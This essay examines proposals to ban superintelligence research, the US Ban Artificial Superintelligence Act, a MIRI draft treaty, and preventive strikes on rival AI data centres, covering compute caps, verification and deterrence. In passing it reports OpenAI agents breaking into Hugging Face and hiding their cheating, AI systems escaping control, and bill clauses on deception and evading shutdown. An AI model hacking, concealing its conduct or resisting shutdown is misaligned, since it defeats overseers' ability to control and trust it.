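# Banning AI research and attacking rival AGI projects: legitimacy, enforcement and the risk of war

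## What is proposed, and the terms needed to judge it

Several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are trying to build artificial intelligence (AI) that equals or surpasses people at almost any kind of mental work. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs about as well as capable humans across most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence is AI far better than humans at nearly all of them. Some researchers and politicians hold that nobody should build superintelligence, at least until someone knows how to control it. Some security analysts worry more that one particular country will build it first. These worries have led to proposals for a legal ban on developing advanced AI and for the use of force against projects that continue.

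As of late 2026, a Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is in committee in both houses of the US Congress, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* reports that Jacob Stokes, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, has written about missile strikes on Chinese data centres. Armed forces have already hit data centres in the Gulf, Russia and Ukraine, in two wars that did not begin over AI. Hall's (2026) *Why Data Centers Have Become Military Targets* describes these attacks as a new front.

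Either measure can be adopted without the other. The US bill would rely on a new federal department and the courts, not on attacks, with prison terms of up to 20 years for some violations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). In CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by contrast, Stokes discusses strikes without a ban. He recommends that Washington run an exercise to test when and how it might stop China from developing AGI, and that it prepare to steal the technology if China gets it first, which a government would not plan to do if it wanted AGI outlawed. Others want both measures. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called in 2023 for a worldwide halt that states would be willing to defend with airstrikes.

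### Two reasons to stop a project

One reason is that any builder might lose control of what it builds. Barnett and Scher (2025) make a strong version of this argument in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from MIRI. They expect the field, on its current course, to produce superintelligence with little or no understanding of how the systems work and no robust means of steering them. By default, they argue, AI then disempowers humanity and probably kills it. If they are right, a careful laboratory in a democracy would face much the same danger as a reckless one elsewhere, so the remedy has to cover everyone, including the state that proposes it.

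Barnett and Scher want a global halt on frontier AI until the field has good reason to be confident that it can continue without catastrophe, which they think could take decades. Strictly, this is a moratorium, which ends when a stated condition is met, rather than a ban, which is permanent. The US bill combines the two. It would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause other advanced AI until a new department had set safety rules.

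The other reason is that a rival might succeed. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI is short for artificial superintelligence) restates this argument from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. They argue that great powers will fear for their security and even their survival if a rival builds superintelligence alone, and will therefore stop it by force, with cyberattacks or with strikes on data centres and energy supply. In the simplest version, the danger is that the superintelligence works and obeys its owner. This gives a state a reason to stop its rival's project but not its own.

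These two fears are hard to reconcile. If nobody can control a superintelligence, a rival that builds one will lose control along with everybody else rather than dominate the world. If the rival could control it, perhaps the attacker could too, and the strongest reason for forbidding everyone to build it would no longer hold. A government that does not know whether superintelligence can be controlled may reasonably hold both fears. CNAS, for instance, lists loss of control, economic growth and new military capabilities among five ways in which AGI could shift power between the United States and China. But the government must still choose between different measures.

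The arguments also need different amounts of evidence. Someone arguing for a universal ban need not show that loss of control is the default outcome, although Barnett and Scher believe it is. A substantial chance might be enough, because nobody could undo the result. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, supported the US bill on roughly that basis, saying that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong". The argument from rivalry depends on more assumptions. The rival has to be close to success, keep control of the system, and then turn it into power. CNAS particularly doubts the last of these. It argues that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a state would have to apply it to valuable tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives, and sometimes that would not work.

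Suppose that state A disables a data centre in state B in the middle of a large training run. If both states have signed a treaty that forbids such runs everywhere and provides for force against violators, and A has closed its own projects while B has refused to, the attack is law enforcement. B could have avoided it by closing its projects too, and A would face the same treatment for the same offence. If there is no treaty, and A has a project of its own some months behind B's, the same attack is an act of rivalry that lets A finish first. The damage would be the same in both cases, and A would probably claim in both to be protecting mankind, so what A does in its own laboratories is better evidence of which kind of attack it is.

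Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as low under an internationally coordinated halt and high in a world where states hold each other back by threatening sabotage. They rate the risk of loss of control as low in the first case and middling in the second. These ratings are the judgements of people who favour a halt, not measurements. The low rating for war applies to a halt that the world has coordinated, so it is weak evidence about a ban that others try to impose on a great power that has rejected it.

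### Compute, data centres and why the sites are few

A developer trains a large AI model by repeatedly running data through it, measuring its errors and adjusting its internal numbers. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) this takes. Legislators like it as a threshold because a developer can estimate it before training, when nobody can be sure what the model will be able to do. The House version of the US bill applies to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations.

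An Nvidia H100, the chip analysts usually use as a unit for counting AI hardware, performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. One H100 would need almost 800 years to perform 10²⁵ operations. Ten thousand working together with no loss of efficiency would need about a month. In the usual method of training, the chips constantly exchange results, so slow connections leave expensive hardware idle. Developers therefore pack the chips close together, with very fast links and enough power and cooling for all of them.

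Developers experiment on AI models, train them and run finished ones for customers in data centres. *Data centers*, by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, gives a working definition of a data centre as one or more buildings near each other, usually within about 10 km, with a common owner or operator and hardware specialised for AI. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists a site at New Carlisle, shared by Amazon and Anthropic, as the largest in November, with about 1,037 megawatts of power for computing. San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Sites this large are hard to hide, and they cost tens of billions of dollars, so few companies can afford one.

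The world's AI computing capacity is spread across many places. When Epoch AI began its public database of large sites, thirteen large US data centres held about 15% of the AI computing capacity delivered worldwide, according to its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. Ownership is more concentrated than location. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* reports that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. This concentration helps a regulator, who deals with owners, more than an attacker, who must target physical sites. Most AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*.

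Training a frontier model takes many thousands of advanced chips, which for now favours a small number of very large sites. Barnett and Scher warn that this could change. If developers learned to train across scattered sites, or with far fewer chips, a ban that relies on counting compute and a plan to attack data centres would both be harder to carry out.

The terms AGI and superintelligence also need care. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's own summary of the bill, counts a system as superintelligence if it can "match" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which would include AGI. The Standard reports that the House bill uses "surpasses" instead. According to CNAS, AGI may not arrive at a moment that anyone can observe. If so, a plan to act when a rival is "about to reach AGI" would have no clear trigger.

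### Preventive attack, deterrence and escalation

A preemptive attack is an attack on an enemy that the attacker believes is about to strike. A preventive attack is one that a state makes to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, when the rival is not about to strike. Training a large model does not in itself mean that a country is about to strike anyone, so most of the attacks under discussion would be preventive. The attacker could call one preemptive only if it had reason to think that the rival was about to attack, with its AI or some other weapon.

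Writers in both the United States and China confuse preemption with prevention. An article from CNAS (2025) puts "military preemption" to ensure that no one can build AGI at one end of the policy debate. *Military strikes on China's data centers*, an angry reply to the Stokes report in the Chinese newspaper Global Times, objects to the idea of a "preemptive strike". Both are describing prevention. Calling it "preemptive" favours the attacker, since the word implies that the other side was already about to attack.

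Imminence is harder to apply when a state attacks to enforce a universal ban, because the attacker fears an accident in the other state's laboratory more than it fears that state's army. It might claim that an accident is imminent even though no attack is, and that claim does not fit well into the usual distinction between preemptive and preventive attacks.

Deterrence means preventing an act by threatening to make it fail, for example by wrecking a training run, or to punish it, for example with sanctions or retaliation elsewhere. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a proposal to restrain the whole AI competition in this way, with states threatening to sabotage any rival's bid for dominance. For a threat to deter, the other side has to know what would trigger it and believe that the threatener would carry it out. It also has to believe that it will be safe if it holds back, which depends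 on why the threatener wants the project stopped. Under a universal ban, a state that stops can check that the others have stopped too, whereas in a rivalry it would see the threatener pull ahead.

Deterrence succeeds when no attack takes place, so proposing to be ready to bomb is different from proposing to bomb. That readiness is of little use, though, if everyone knows that nobody would give the order.

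Sabotage is covert or deniable damage to a project, by cyber or physical means, that stops short of open attack. A kinetic attack destroys things physically, with missiles, bombs or drones. Strategists rank such options from mild to severe on an escalation ladder. For an AI project, the steps might be diplomatic protest, export controls on chips, sabotage, a kinetic attack on a data centre, fighting between armed forces and, at the top, the use of nuclear weapons. Stokes, who ranks his options this way, thinks cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation and calls missiles and bombs the most dangerous choice.

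An escalation ladder helps identify options between doing nothing and bombing, but only one side draws it up. Escalation means that a conflict becomes more violent, spreads to more places or draws in more parties, whether or not anyone intends it. It can start when the target considers an attack more serious than the attacker did. A Global Times editorial called even talk of armed force against civilian infrastructure indistinguishable from terrorism, and reminded readers that China and the United States are both nuclear powers. The editorial is not a military plan, but an American planner who classes a strike on a data centre as a limited measure cannot be sure that Beijing would see it the same way.

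### The order of the questions

Judging a proposal of this kind requires knowing, first, whether it would stop everyone or only one rival, and exactly what it would forbid. The second question is how reliably breaches can be detected. A ban whose breaches go unseen restrains only the honest, and a false alarm could lead to the bombing of the wrong site. The third question is what would get states to join and comply without force, since force would be unnecessary wherever that worked.

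Where a ban does not work, anyone judging these proposals has to ask who could lawfully authorise force, and whether the threat of sabotage might be enough on its own. If the threat fails, they have to ask what an attack would achieve and for how long, because delaying a project by a few months is different from ending it. The remaining questions are about war: when a state would choose to attack first, how such an attack could spread, and what governments could do beforehand to reduce the pressure to attack.

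## What a ban would forbid

Suppose a company devises a better training method, uses it in a month-long run on thousands of chips, and finds in testing that the model can help someone design a pathogen. A law could apply at three points. It could forbid the research that led to the method or its publication, any training run above a certain amount of compute, or systems with specified capabilities. Under a ban on capabilities, the company might not know it had broken the law until it tested the finished model.

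A ban on research applies earliest. It would cover an idea that makes training cheaper before anyone had used it, even if the person who thought of it owned no chips. It would miss people working in private, and it would not stop a company from running a known method on more hardware. It is also the hardest of these laws to apply. A court might have to decide whether a paper on saving memory during training counted as research towards superintelligence, when the same technique makes a translation program cheaper to run. British law on human embryos is a research ban that works, but it relies on a clearer line than anyone has found in AI research. Since the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act of 1990, keeping an embryo alive in a laboratory for more than 14 days has been a crime, and an inspector can check this with little more than the laboratory's records.

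A compute threshold comes closer to a workable rule, because an inspector can calculate compute by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and running time. Under a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, a 30-day run on ten thousand H100s would be illegal, but the same run stopped after 28 days would be legal. But compute is only a rough guide to danger. Researchers have used Evo, a family of models trained on DNA, to design viruses that infect bacteria, and the largest Evo model took roughly 2 × 10²⁴ operations to train, a fifth of that threshold. Developers can also improve a model after the main training run. Davidson and colleagues estimated in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) that many such improvements helped as much as increasing training compute at least fivefold, usually at less than 1% of the original training cost.

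A law that bans specific capabilities directly targets the abilities people fear, so it would allow a large model that is harmless but forbid a small one that is dangerous. However, developers have to build a system before anyone can test it, and testers who find no dangerous capability may simply not have found the right prompt. In court, each side would present its own experts and tests.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

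Sanders and Casar announced their bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it three weeks later. It would permanently ban superintelligence and certain other capabilities, and would impose a temporary pause that depends on compute.

The first summary from Sanders and Casar defined superintelligence to include any system that someone could easily modify to match human performance. By 23 September, the sponsors had dropped the word "match". Their release of that date, preserved in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, said a system had to exceed human performance "across most domains". OpenAI had released its model Astra on the day of the first announcement, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might qualify as AGI. Under the first wording, a prosecutor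 could have offered Brockman's remark as evidence that OpenAI had already built a forbidden system. The later wording would require evidence that Astra exceeded human performance across most domains.

Neither summary specifies which humans to compare the system with. Astra might beat the average adult in most fields while losing to the best specialist in each. This matters in a criminal law because American courts can strike down one that does not give people fair notice of what it prohibits. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court threw out a clause that covered crimes posing a "serious potential risk" of injury, partly because judges had to guess how much risk was enough. A defendant charged with building a system that exceeds humans "across most domains" would have a similar complaint.

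The definition's second branch covers any AI able to destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government. The first summary also included "undermining" the government, which might have covered a good propaganda tool, but the later one drops the word. Inspectors cannot directly test an AI's ability to destroy or disempower humanity, so they would have to infer it from lesser skills, some of which the bill also bans.

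Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists "superintelligence precursor characteristics" that include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. The Hong Kong news site HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* adds evading shutdown commands, carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks and recursive self-improvement. Casar drew particular attention to recursive self-improvement, which Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* explains as AI models building more advanced versions of themselves without human input.

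This list could matter more than the definition of superintelligence, because some existing systems seem to fall under it. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, they also tried to hide their cheating and coordination, according to Axios. The break-in was an unauthorised cyberattack, and the concealment was, on most readings, deception. HK01 reports that the ban extends to owning or funding such systems, so a strict court might find that several companies were already breaking the law on the day it took effect. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* says, however, that the bill would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot. The ban's reach depends heavily on what "deceive humans" means. Almost any chatbot can write a convincing lie if a user asks for one, but far fewer mislead their own operators unprompted,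 and a law aimed at those would need to specify that.

Under the bill, the new Department of Artificial Intelligence would supervise the destruction of superintelligence, but only the removal of dangerous capabilities from other systems. It is unclear how such repairs fit with the pause. The Standard reports that, until the department is fully staffed and has issued its safety rules, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune an advanced system, or deploy one that was not yet on the market. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, is one of the main ways developers correct bad behaviour. Read literally, the pause would let a faulty model stay on sale but forbid its maker to retrain it.

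The pause would cover models well below the current frontier. Its threshold is half the roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations that Epoch AI estimates it took to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. The length of the pause would depend on how quickly the federal government could staff a department. It could end without anyone showing that advanced AI had become safe, and Congress could prolong it by withholding the money for hiring.

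After the pause, the department would run a licensing system. Companies would submit plans before developing an advanced model and obtain final approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call. The department could also order a dangerous system to be disconnected from the internet, modified or disabled, according to Tom's Guide. Licensing is probably the most workable part of the bill, because a regulator can refuse a licence if a company has failed to show that its system is safe, whereas a criminal court has to presume that the company is innocent.

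The long prison terms are for reckless violations by company decision-makers and by people outside any company. HK01 reports that employees who are not decision-makers would face a ten-year ban from the industry. Companies could forfeit assets and intellectual property. They could also face what Sanders and Casar call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as forced dissolution and the loss of the company's charter.

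Recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a substantial and unjustified risk. A prosecutor would therefore have to prove only that an executive saw a serious chance that a training run would produce a forbidden system and went ahead. The prosecutor would not have to prove that the executive knew what the run would produce, which nobody can know for certain. The companies have supplied some of the evidence themselves. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all acknowledged cases of their AI escaping control and hacking other companies. It also quotes earlier promises by all three to stop or pause if their technology advanced faster than their safeguards.

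### The limits in the MIRI draft

In November 2025 Aaron Scher, Peter Barnett and two colleagues at MIRI published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It relies less on judging what a finished system can do. Its parties would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Ten thousand H100s would reach the upper limit in about three days. A separate limit of 10²³ on post-training, the additional training that turns a raw model into a usable product, would prevent developers from using large amounts of compute to improve an existing model.

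Unlike the American bill, which does not directly restrict research according to its sponsors' summaries, the draft treaty would. It would restrict work that advances AI towards superintelligence, such as more efficient training methods, and work that would make the treaty harder to verify, such as methods for training on scattered or ordinary consumer hardware. Existing AI applications would remain available. As a last resort, the parties would use force to uphold the treaty.

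A treaty that only capped compute would be simpler and would threaten fewer people with prosecution. The case for going further is that a fixed cap gets weaker every year.

### How a threshold erodes

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. If the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of *g* each year, then after *t* years a training run at the compute cap *C* can reach a capability that once required *C* × *gᵗ*. To hold capability at its original level, the legislator has to lower the cap to *C* / *gᵗ*.

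If training runs are capped at 10²⁵ operations and training efficiency triples each year, a legal run after two years can match one that would have taken 9 × 10²⁵ operations at the start. To keep capability constant, the cap would have to fall to about 1.1 × 10²⁴. If efficiency grew sixfold each year, the cap would have to fall to about 2.8 × 10²³ over the same two years, roughly what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. The table applies the same arithmetic to a wider range of rates and gives the number of H100s that would reach each new cap in 30 days, compared with about 9,600 for the original cap.

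| Yearly efficiency gain | What a 10²⁵ run is worth after two years | Cap that holds capability still | H100s needed to reach that cap in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 3.2 × 10²⁵ | 3.1 × 10²⁴ | 3,000 |
| 3 times | 9 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 1,100 |
| 6 times | 3.6 × 10²⁶ | 2.8 × 10²³ | 270 |
| 60 times | 3.6 × 10²⁸ | 2.8 × 10²¹ | 3 |

Estimates of the true rate cover most of this range. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) compared more than 200 results from models built between 2012 and 2023. It found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a yearly gain of a little under 3 times. The 95% interval was 5 to 14 months, or a yearly gain of between 1.8 and 5.3 times. In January 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed that the gain was about 4 times a year. Scher, who co-wrote the MIRI draft,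 has since argued that it might be as high as 60 times a year for developers catching up with a capability somebody else has already reached.

The bottom row is unreliable as a forecast, because catching up is easier than leading. This is partly because a later developer can train on the outputs of a stronger model, and under a ban that worked there would be no new leader to copy. The gains also may not reach small models at all. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) reran important innovations at small scale and could explain only a small part of the improvement that Ho and colleagues had measured. Most of the rest came from methods whose advantage grows with the size of the run, above all the transformer, the design behind today's language models. If that pattern holds, a cap slows the progress that would make it less effective, because it keeps everyone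 at the scale where new methods help least.

Even so, a legislator who assumes the threshold won't erode will be wrong within a year. The Standard reports that the American bill would let the head of the new department adjust the threshold annually. If the threshold erodes threefold a year, it would drift no further than that between revisions. But each reduction brings more people under the law. A cap that takes ten thousand chips to reach affects a few companies, while one that takes 270 affects universities and start-ups. They will lobby against it, and the head of the department could give in and raise the cap.

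Restricting research might help here. If a ban on efficiency research cut the yearly gain from 3 times to 1.5 times, the cap would only have to fall to about 4.4 × 10²⁴ over two years. Reaching that level would still take more than 4,000 H100s running for a month. Nobody knows whether a ban could have that much effect.

### Banning the research itself

The best-known argument for giving up a line of research is older than the present AI industry. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, made it in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000), an essay for *Wired*. He worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics (including intelligent machines). Building a nuclear weapon takes rare materials and large installations, which governments can guard. Joy expected the new technologies to need neither, so that knowledge alone would let a small group do enormous damage. Their products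 might also copy themselves, whereas a bomb goes off once. He concluded that people would have to limit their pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge, which he called relinquishment. He took encouragement from the American decision to give up biological weapons.

Frontier AI differs somewhat from what Joy expected. It needs enormous installations, so for now governments can control it without controlling what people know. His argument gets stronger as the hardware requirement falls, because a capability that three chips could produce would be much like the technologies he described.

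The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose predictions had alarmed Joy, replied in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) that dangerous technologies grow out of thousands of small advances, most of them harmless and useful, so relinquishing a whole field would require something like a totalitarian state. He thought it would also drive the work underground, where the least responsible people would continue it, and people who might have built defences would lack the tools. He accepted what he called fine-grained relinquishment, such as a rule against building machines that can replicate themselves in the natural environment. Against other dangers he trusted in defence, citing computer viruses, which have done a great deal of damage without bringing down the internet.

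Kurzweil's point about small advances is a good one, and a court would face the same difficulty with the paper on saving memory. His warning about work going underground is weaker while frontier training needs a site that draws as much power as a city, because researchers could share ideas in secret but not test them at full scale. The comparison with computer viruses assumes that society survives the first attack and learns from it. It fails if, as people who want a ban expect, society would not survive the first failure of a superintelligence. A good deal of this dispute therefore depends on whether the first serious accident would be survivable, which neither man could show.

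Free speech is a more immediate obstacle, at least in the United States. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000) a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code, and courts are very reluctant to stop a publication in advance. In 1979, however, a judge barred *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case a few months later, after a newspaper had printed similar information. Supporters of a ban can answer that a large experiment is conduct, which the state may license much as it licenses work with dangerous germs, and that a law could regulate experiments but not papers. Such a law might well survive in court, but it would slow efficiency gains less, because some of the best ideas fit in a few pages and anyone could still publish them.

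Another objection is that a ban would deprive people of AI's benefits. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, called banning advances in AI "a profound mistake" on the day Sanders and Casar announced their bill (ITIF 2026). Its president, Daniel Castro, listed medical breakthroughs, scientific research, productivity and lower costs for families among the benefits of more capable systems. Casar's answer, according to Roll Call, is that the bill would not pause all AI and that he too is excited about medical breakthroughs.

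This answer is partly right. Epoch AI estimates that AlphaFold 2, the protein-structure prediction program that earned its makers a Nobel Prize, took about 3 × 10²¹ operations to train, too few to require even monitoring under the MIRI draft. But Castro was talking about more capable general systems, and nobody can say which cures would come only from those. Supporters of a halt reply that humanity could still get the benefits later, but could not recover from extinction. That is true, but patients who died during the halt would never benefit, and Barnett and Scher think it might last for decades. The objection is strongest for people who think catastrophe is unlikely.

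The last objection is that safety researchers need to run the same experiments as other AI researchers. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method of training AI on human judgements of its behaviour, partly to help make systems do what people want. It later helped turn raw language models into products such as ChatGPT. A ban on capability research might have stopped this work, and an exemption for safety research would have allowed a large commercial advance. If a moratorium is meant to last until AI is safe, somebody also has to find out how to make it safe.

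The usual reply is that researchers have plenty to learn from existing models. This is a better defence of the MIRI draft, which allows smaller training runs, than of the American pause. Safety researchers sometimes fine-tune a model to behave deceptively and then test whether they can detect or remove the deception. Under the pause as The Standard describes it, doing that with a model above the threshold would be illegal until the department's rules were in place. Congress could fix this by letting the department license particular experiments at supervised sites. The licence would have to specify the model, the compute and the purpose, and an inspector would still have to check that a team licensed to study deception was not also making the model more capable.

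## Whether a breach can be detected

Inspectors know where a licensed laboratory is and can ask to see its experiments. An undeclared breach is harder to detect, especially in a country that refuses to admit inspectors. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) observes that whether states can agree on limits may depend on whether each can check that the others comply. A state that plans to sabotage or bomb a rival's project needs much the same information but usually has less access.

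### What outsiders can see

A large data centre is hard to hide because it takes a year or more to build, and commercial satellites photograph the site throughout. Epoch AI estimates the power capacity of many sites by counting the cooling equipment in these images. Substations and gas turbines are further clues. Chip purchases can also be traced, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips.

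Researchers can reveal a secret project when they stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that the Americans were probably working on a bomb. An analyst today might similarly suspect a secret AI project if a dozen well-known AI researchers left their jobs and stopped publishing.

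These methods work best on the biggest projects. An H100 draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, so the ten thousand chips that could perform 10²⁵ operations in a month would need about 14 megawatts. The site at New Carlisle has more than seventy times that much power. A violator willing to take a year could do the same run on about 800 chips, or reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations with about 80, which would fit in a server room. Satellite photographs would therefore be more useful to a state monitoring a rival's race for AGI than to an agency enforcing a low threshold.

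An outsider cannot see a project's algorithms or tell what its chips are computing, however large the project is. Training a model and serving customers put somewhat different loads on the power supply, but an operator can smooth out the difference. The load also would not show whether the model in training was a translator or a superintelligence. Even the people running a project may not know how close it is to AGI.

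### What each method can prove

Panda (2026) argues in *Trust, but P(verify)* that people who borrow ideas from nuclear arms control often confuse two kinds of checking. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that a country's civilian nuclear programme stays civilian, and tries to detect in time if anyone diverts enough material for a weapon. Arms-control treaties let rival states check each other on terms they negotiate, using methods that range from intrusive inspections to remote sensors. A ban on large training runs would need checks like the IAEA's inside each country, and rivals would also have to believe the results.

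A chip register records who owns each advanced chip and where it is. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the MIRI draft, relies on tracking chips to enforce its compute limits. The physicist Anthony Aguirre argues in his essay *Keep the Future Human* that hardware is suited to tracking because officials can count and audit it, while software crosses borders easily. A complete register would show how much training each owner could do, and cheating would show up as missing chips, for example if a factory had shipped an owner a thousand chips and the owner could account for only nine hundred.

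But the chip register would be incomplete from the start. CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If all 140,000 were as fast as H100s, they could do fourteen training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP at once, each in about a month. A state that makes its own chips, as China does, could also leave some of them unregistered.

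On-site inspection can prove that a building contains what its owner has declared. For thirteen years, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and checked every truck that left for banned SS-20 missiles (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, 2026). At a data centre, the signs of a breach would be undeclared racks, faster connections between chips than the stated work needs, or staff refusing to open a door.

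Inspectors would have more trouble determining what is on the chips. The banned SS-20 missile shared its first stage with the permitted SS-25, and inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026) contrasts this with AI, where a model's code and weights (the numbers that training adjusts) give no external sign of how it will behave. Inspectors also see only what they visit. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes inspecting facilities as one of the IAEA's core powers, yet before 1991 Iraq did secret weapons work at a nuclear complex that the agency regularly visited.

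An audit of training records checks what the chips did. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes one method. Each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model it was working on. The developer would hand over a record of the training run, and inspectors would repeat small parts of the run to see whether they got the same results.

Inspectors would not have to examine every chip to detect a breach. Suppose a site has 10,000 chips and secretly uses 1,000 of them for a forbidden run. If inspectors examine 50 at random, and examining a misused chip always reveals the misuse, the chance of missing the breach is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. A clean audit is good evidence that registered chips did the work their owner claims, but it doesn't cover chips missing from the register. A cheat who splits a run among several companies might also pass each company's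 audit, so someone has to add up the computing used across companies.

Governments can gather intelligence through satellites, intercepted messages, hacking and spies without the target's permission, so they can also monitor states outside the agreement. They might find a new power line to a building with no declared use, or an order for cooling equipment from a firm that owns no registered chips. Such evidence is usually suggestive rather than conclusive. Governments often refuse to publish it for fear of exposing the source, and other states then have to take their word for it.

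A whistleblower can reveal a project's purpose, which no satellite can. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, an Israeli technician, gave a British newspaper photographs from inside the nuclear plant at Dimona. *Radical Optionality*, a set of policy proposals, recommends that staff at frontier AI companies be able to report dangers to the government without fear of retaliation. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, the podcast host Wiblin sees signs that large majorities in the US Congress might support such protection. This protection would do little for an informant in a country whose government runs the forbidden project. Informants can also lie or be mistaken.

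### Why states resist inspection

Monitoring a state's compliance can also reveal information that endangers its security. *Proving the Negative*, in War on the Rocks, considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare and monitor every training run above a set size. To confirm that a run had stayed below the limit, a monitor might ask for chip inventories, network traffic and details of the workload. These could reveal how fast the other state can mobilise its computing power and which sites do national-security work. The article proposes "filterability", meaning that monitors would leave with only the answer about compliance and the inspected state could verify this. The article concedes that it is conjecture whether this can work against a hostile government. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, recommends that the US government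 speed up the development of verification technology for parties that distrust each other.

Even with better instruments, governments would have to decide how much doubt about compliance to accept. In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests, but seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. The Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. War on the Rocks points out that neither number came from a technical expert. The treaty the two governments signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

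The recent record on verification is discouraging. States made 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s, according to AMC Insights (2026). New START, which covered the American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026 without a successor. The dialogue on superintelligence that Washington and Beijing agreed to in September has no verification mechanism, according to *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* in War on the Rocks.

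One response is to forbid only what inspectors can check. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Just Security, 2026), Martin and Kelly propose constraints that outsiders can verify, companies can report and independent auditors can examine. A compute cap could meet that standard with a good register of chips, but a ban on deceptive systems or on research into efficient training probably could not.

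### The observability objection

Deterrence by the threat of sabotage, as in MAIM, requires each side to know roughly how far the other has got, though it needs no agreed inspections. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that neither the United States nor China can count on knowing this, and that mistakes in either direction could be disastrous. American agencies might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, conclude that it was advancing rapidly towards superintelligence, and attack. They might also miss a new model design and do nothing while China gained a permanent lead.

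The article's main example is R1, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. R1 cost much less to develop than American frontier models, partly because of better algorithms, and it surprised senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations. An agency watching only chips and buildings would have had little warning. DeepSeek trained V3, the model R1 builds on, with about 2,000 chips and roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations, under the American bill's threshold.

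The example is ambiguous, though, because DeepSeek had published a detailed technical report on V3 in December 2024. Part of the failure was that people did not see how important a public document was.

AI Frontiers gives other reasons to doubt that a breach can be detected. Progress may come in bursts too fast for spies to report in time. At least a dozen American laboratories work on frontier models, some at several sites, and a foreign intelligence service would have to watch them all. A state that fears sabotage has reason to spread false information that understates its progress. And a spy sent to measure a rival's progress can also steal the technology, so the rival may treat the spying itself as an attack.

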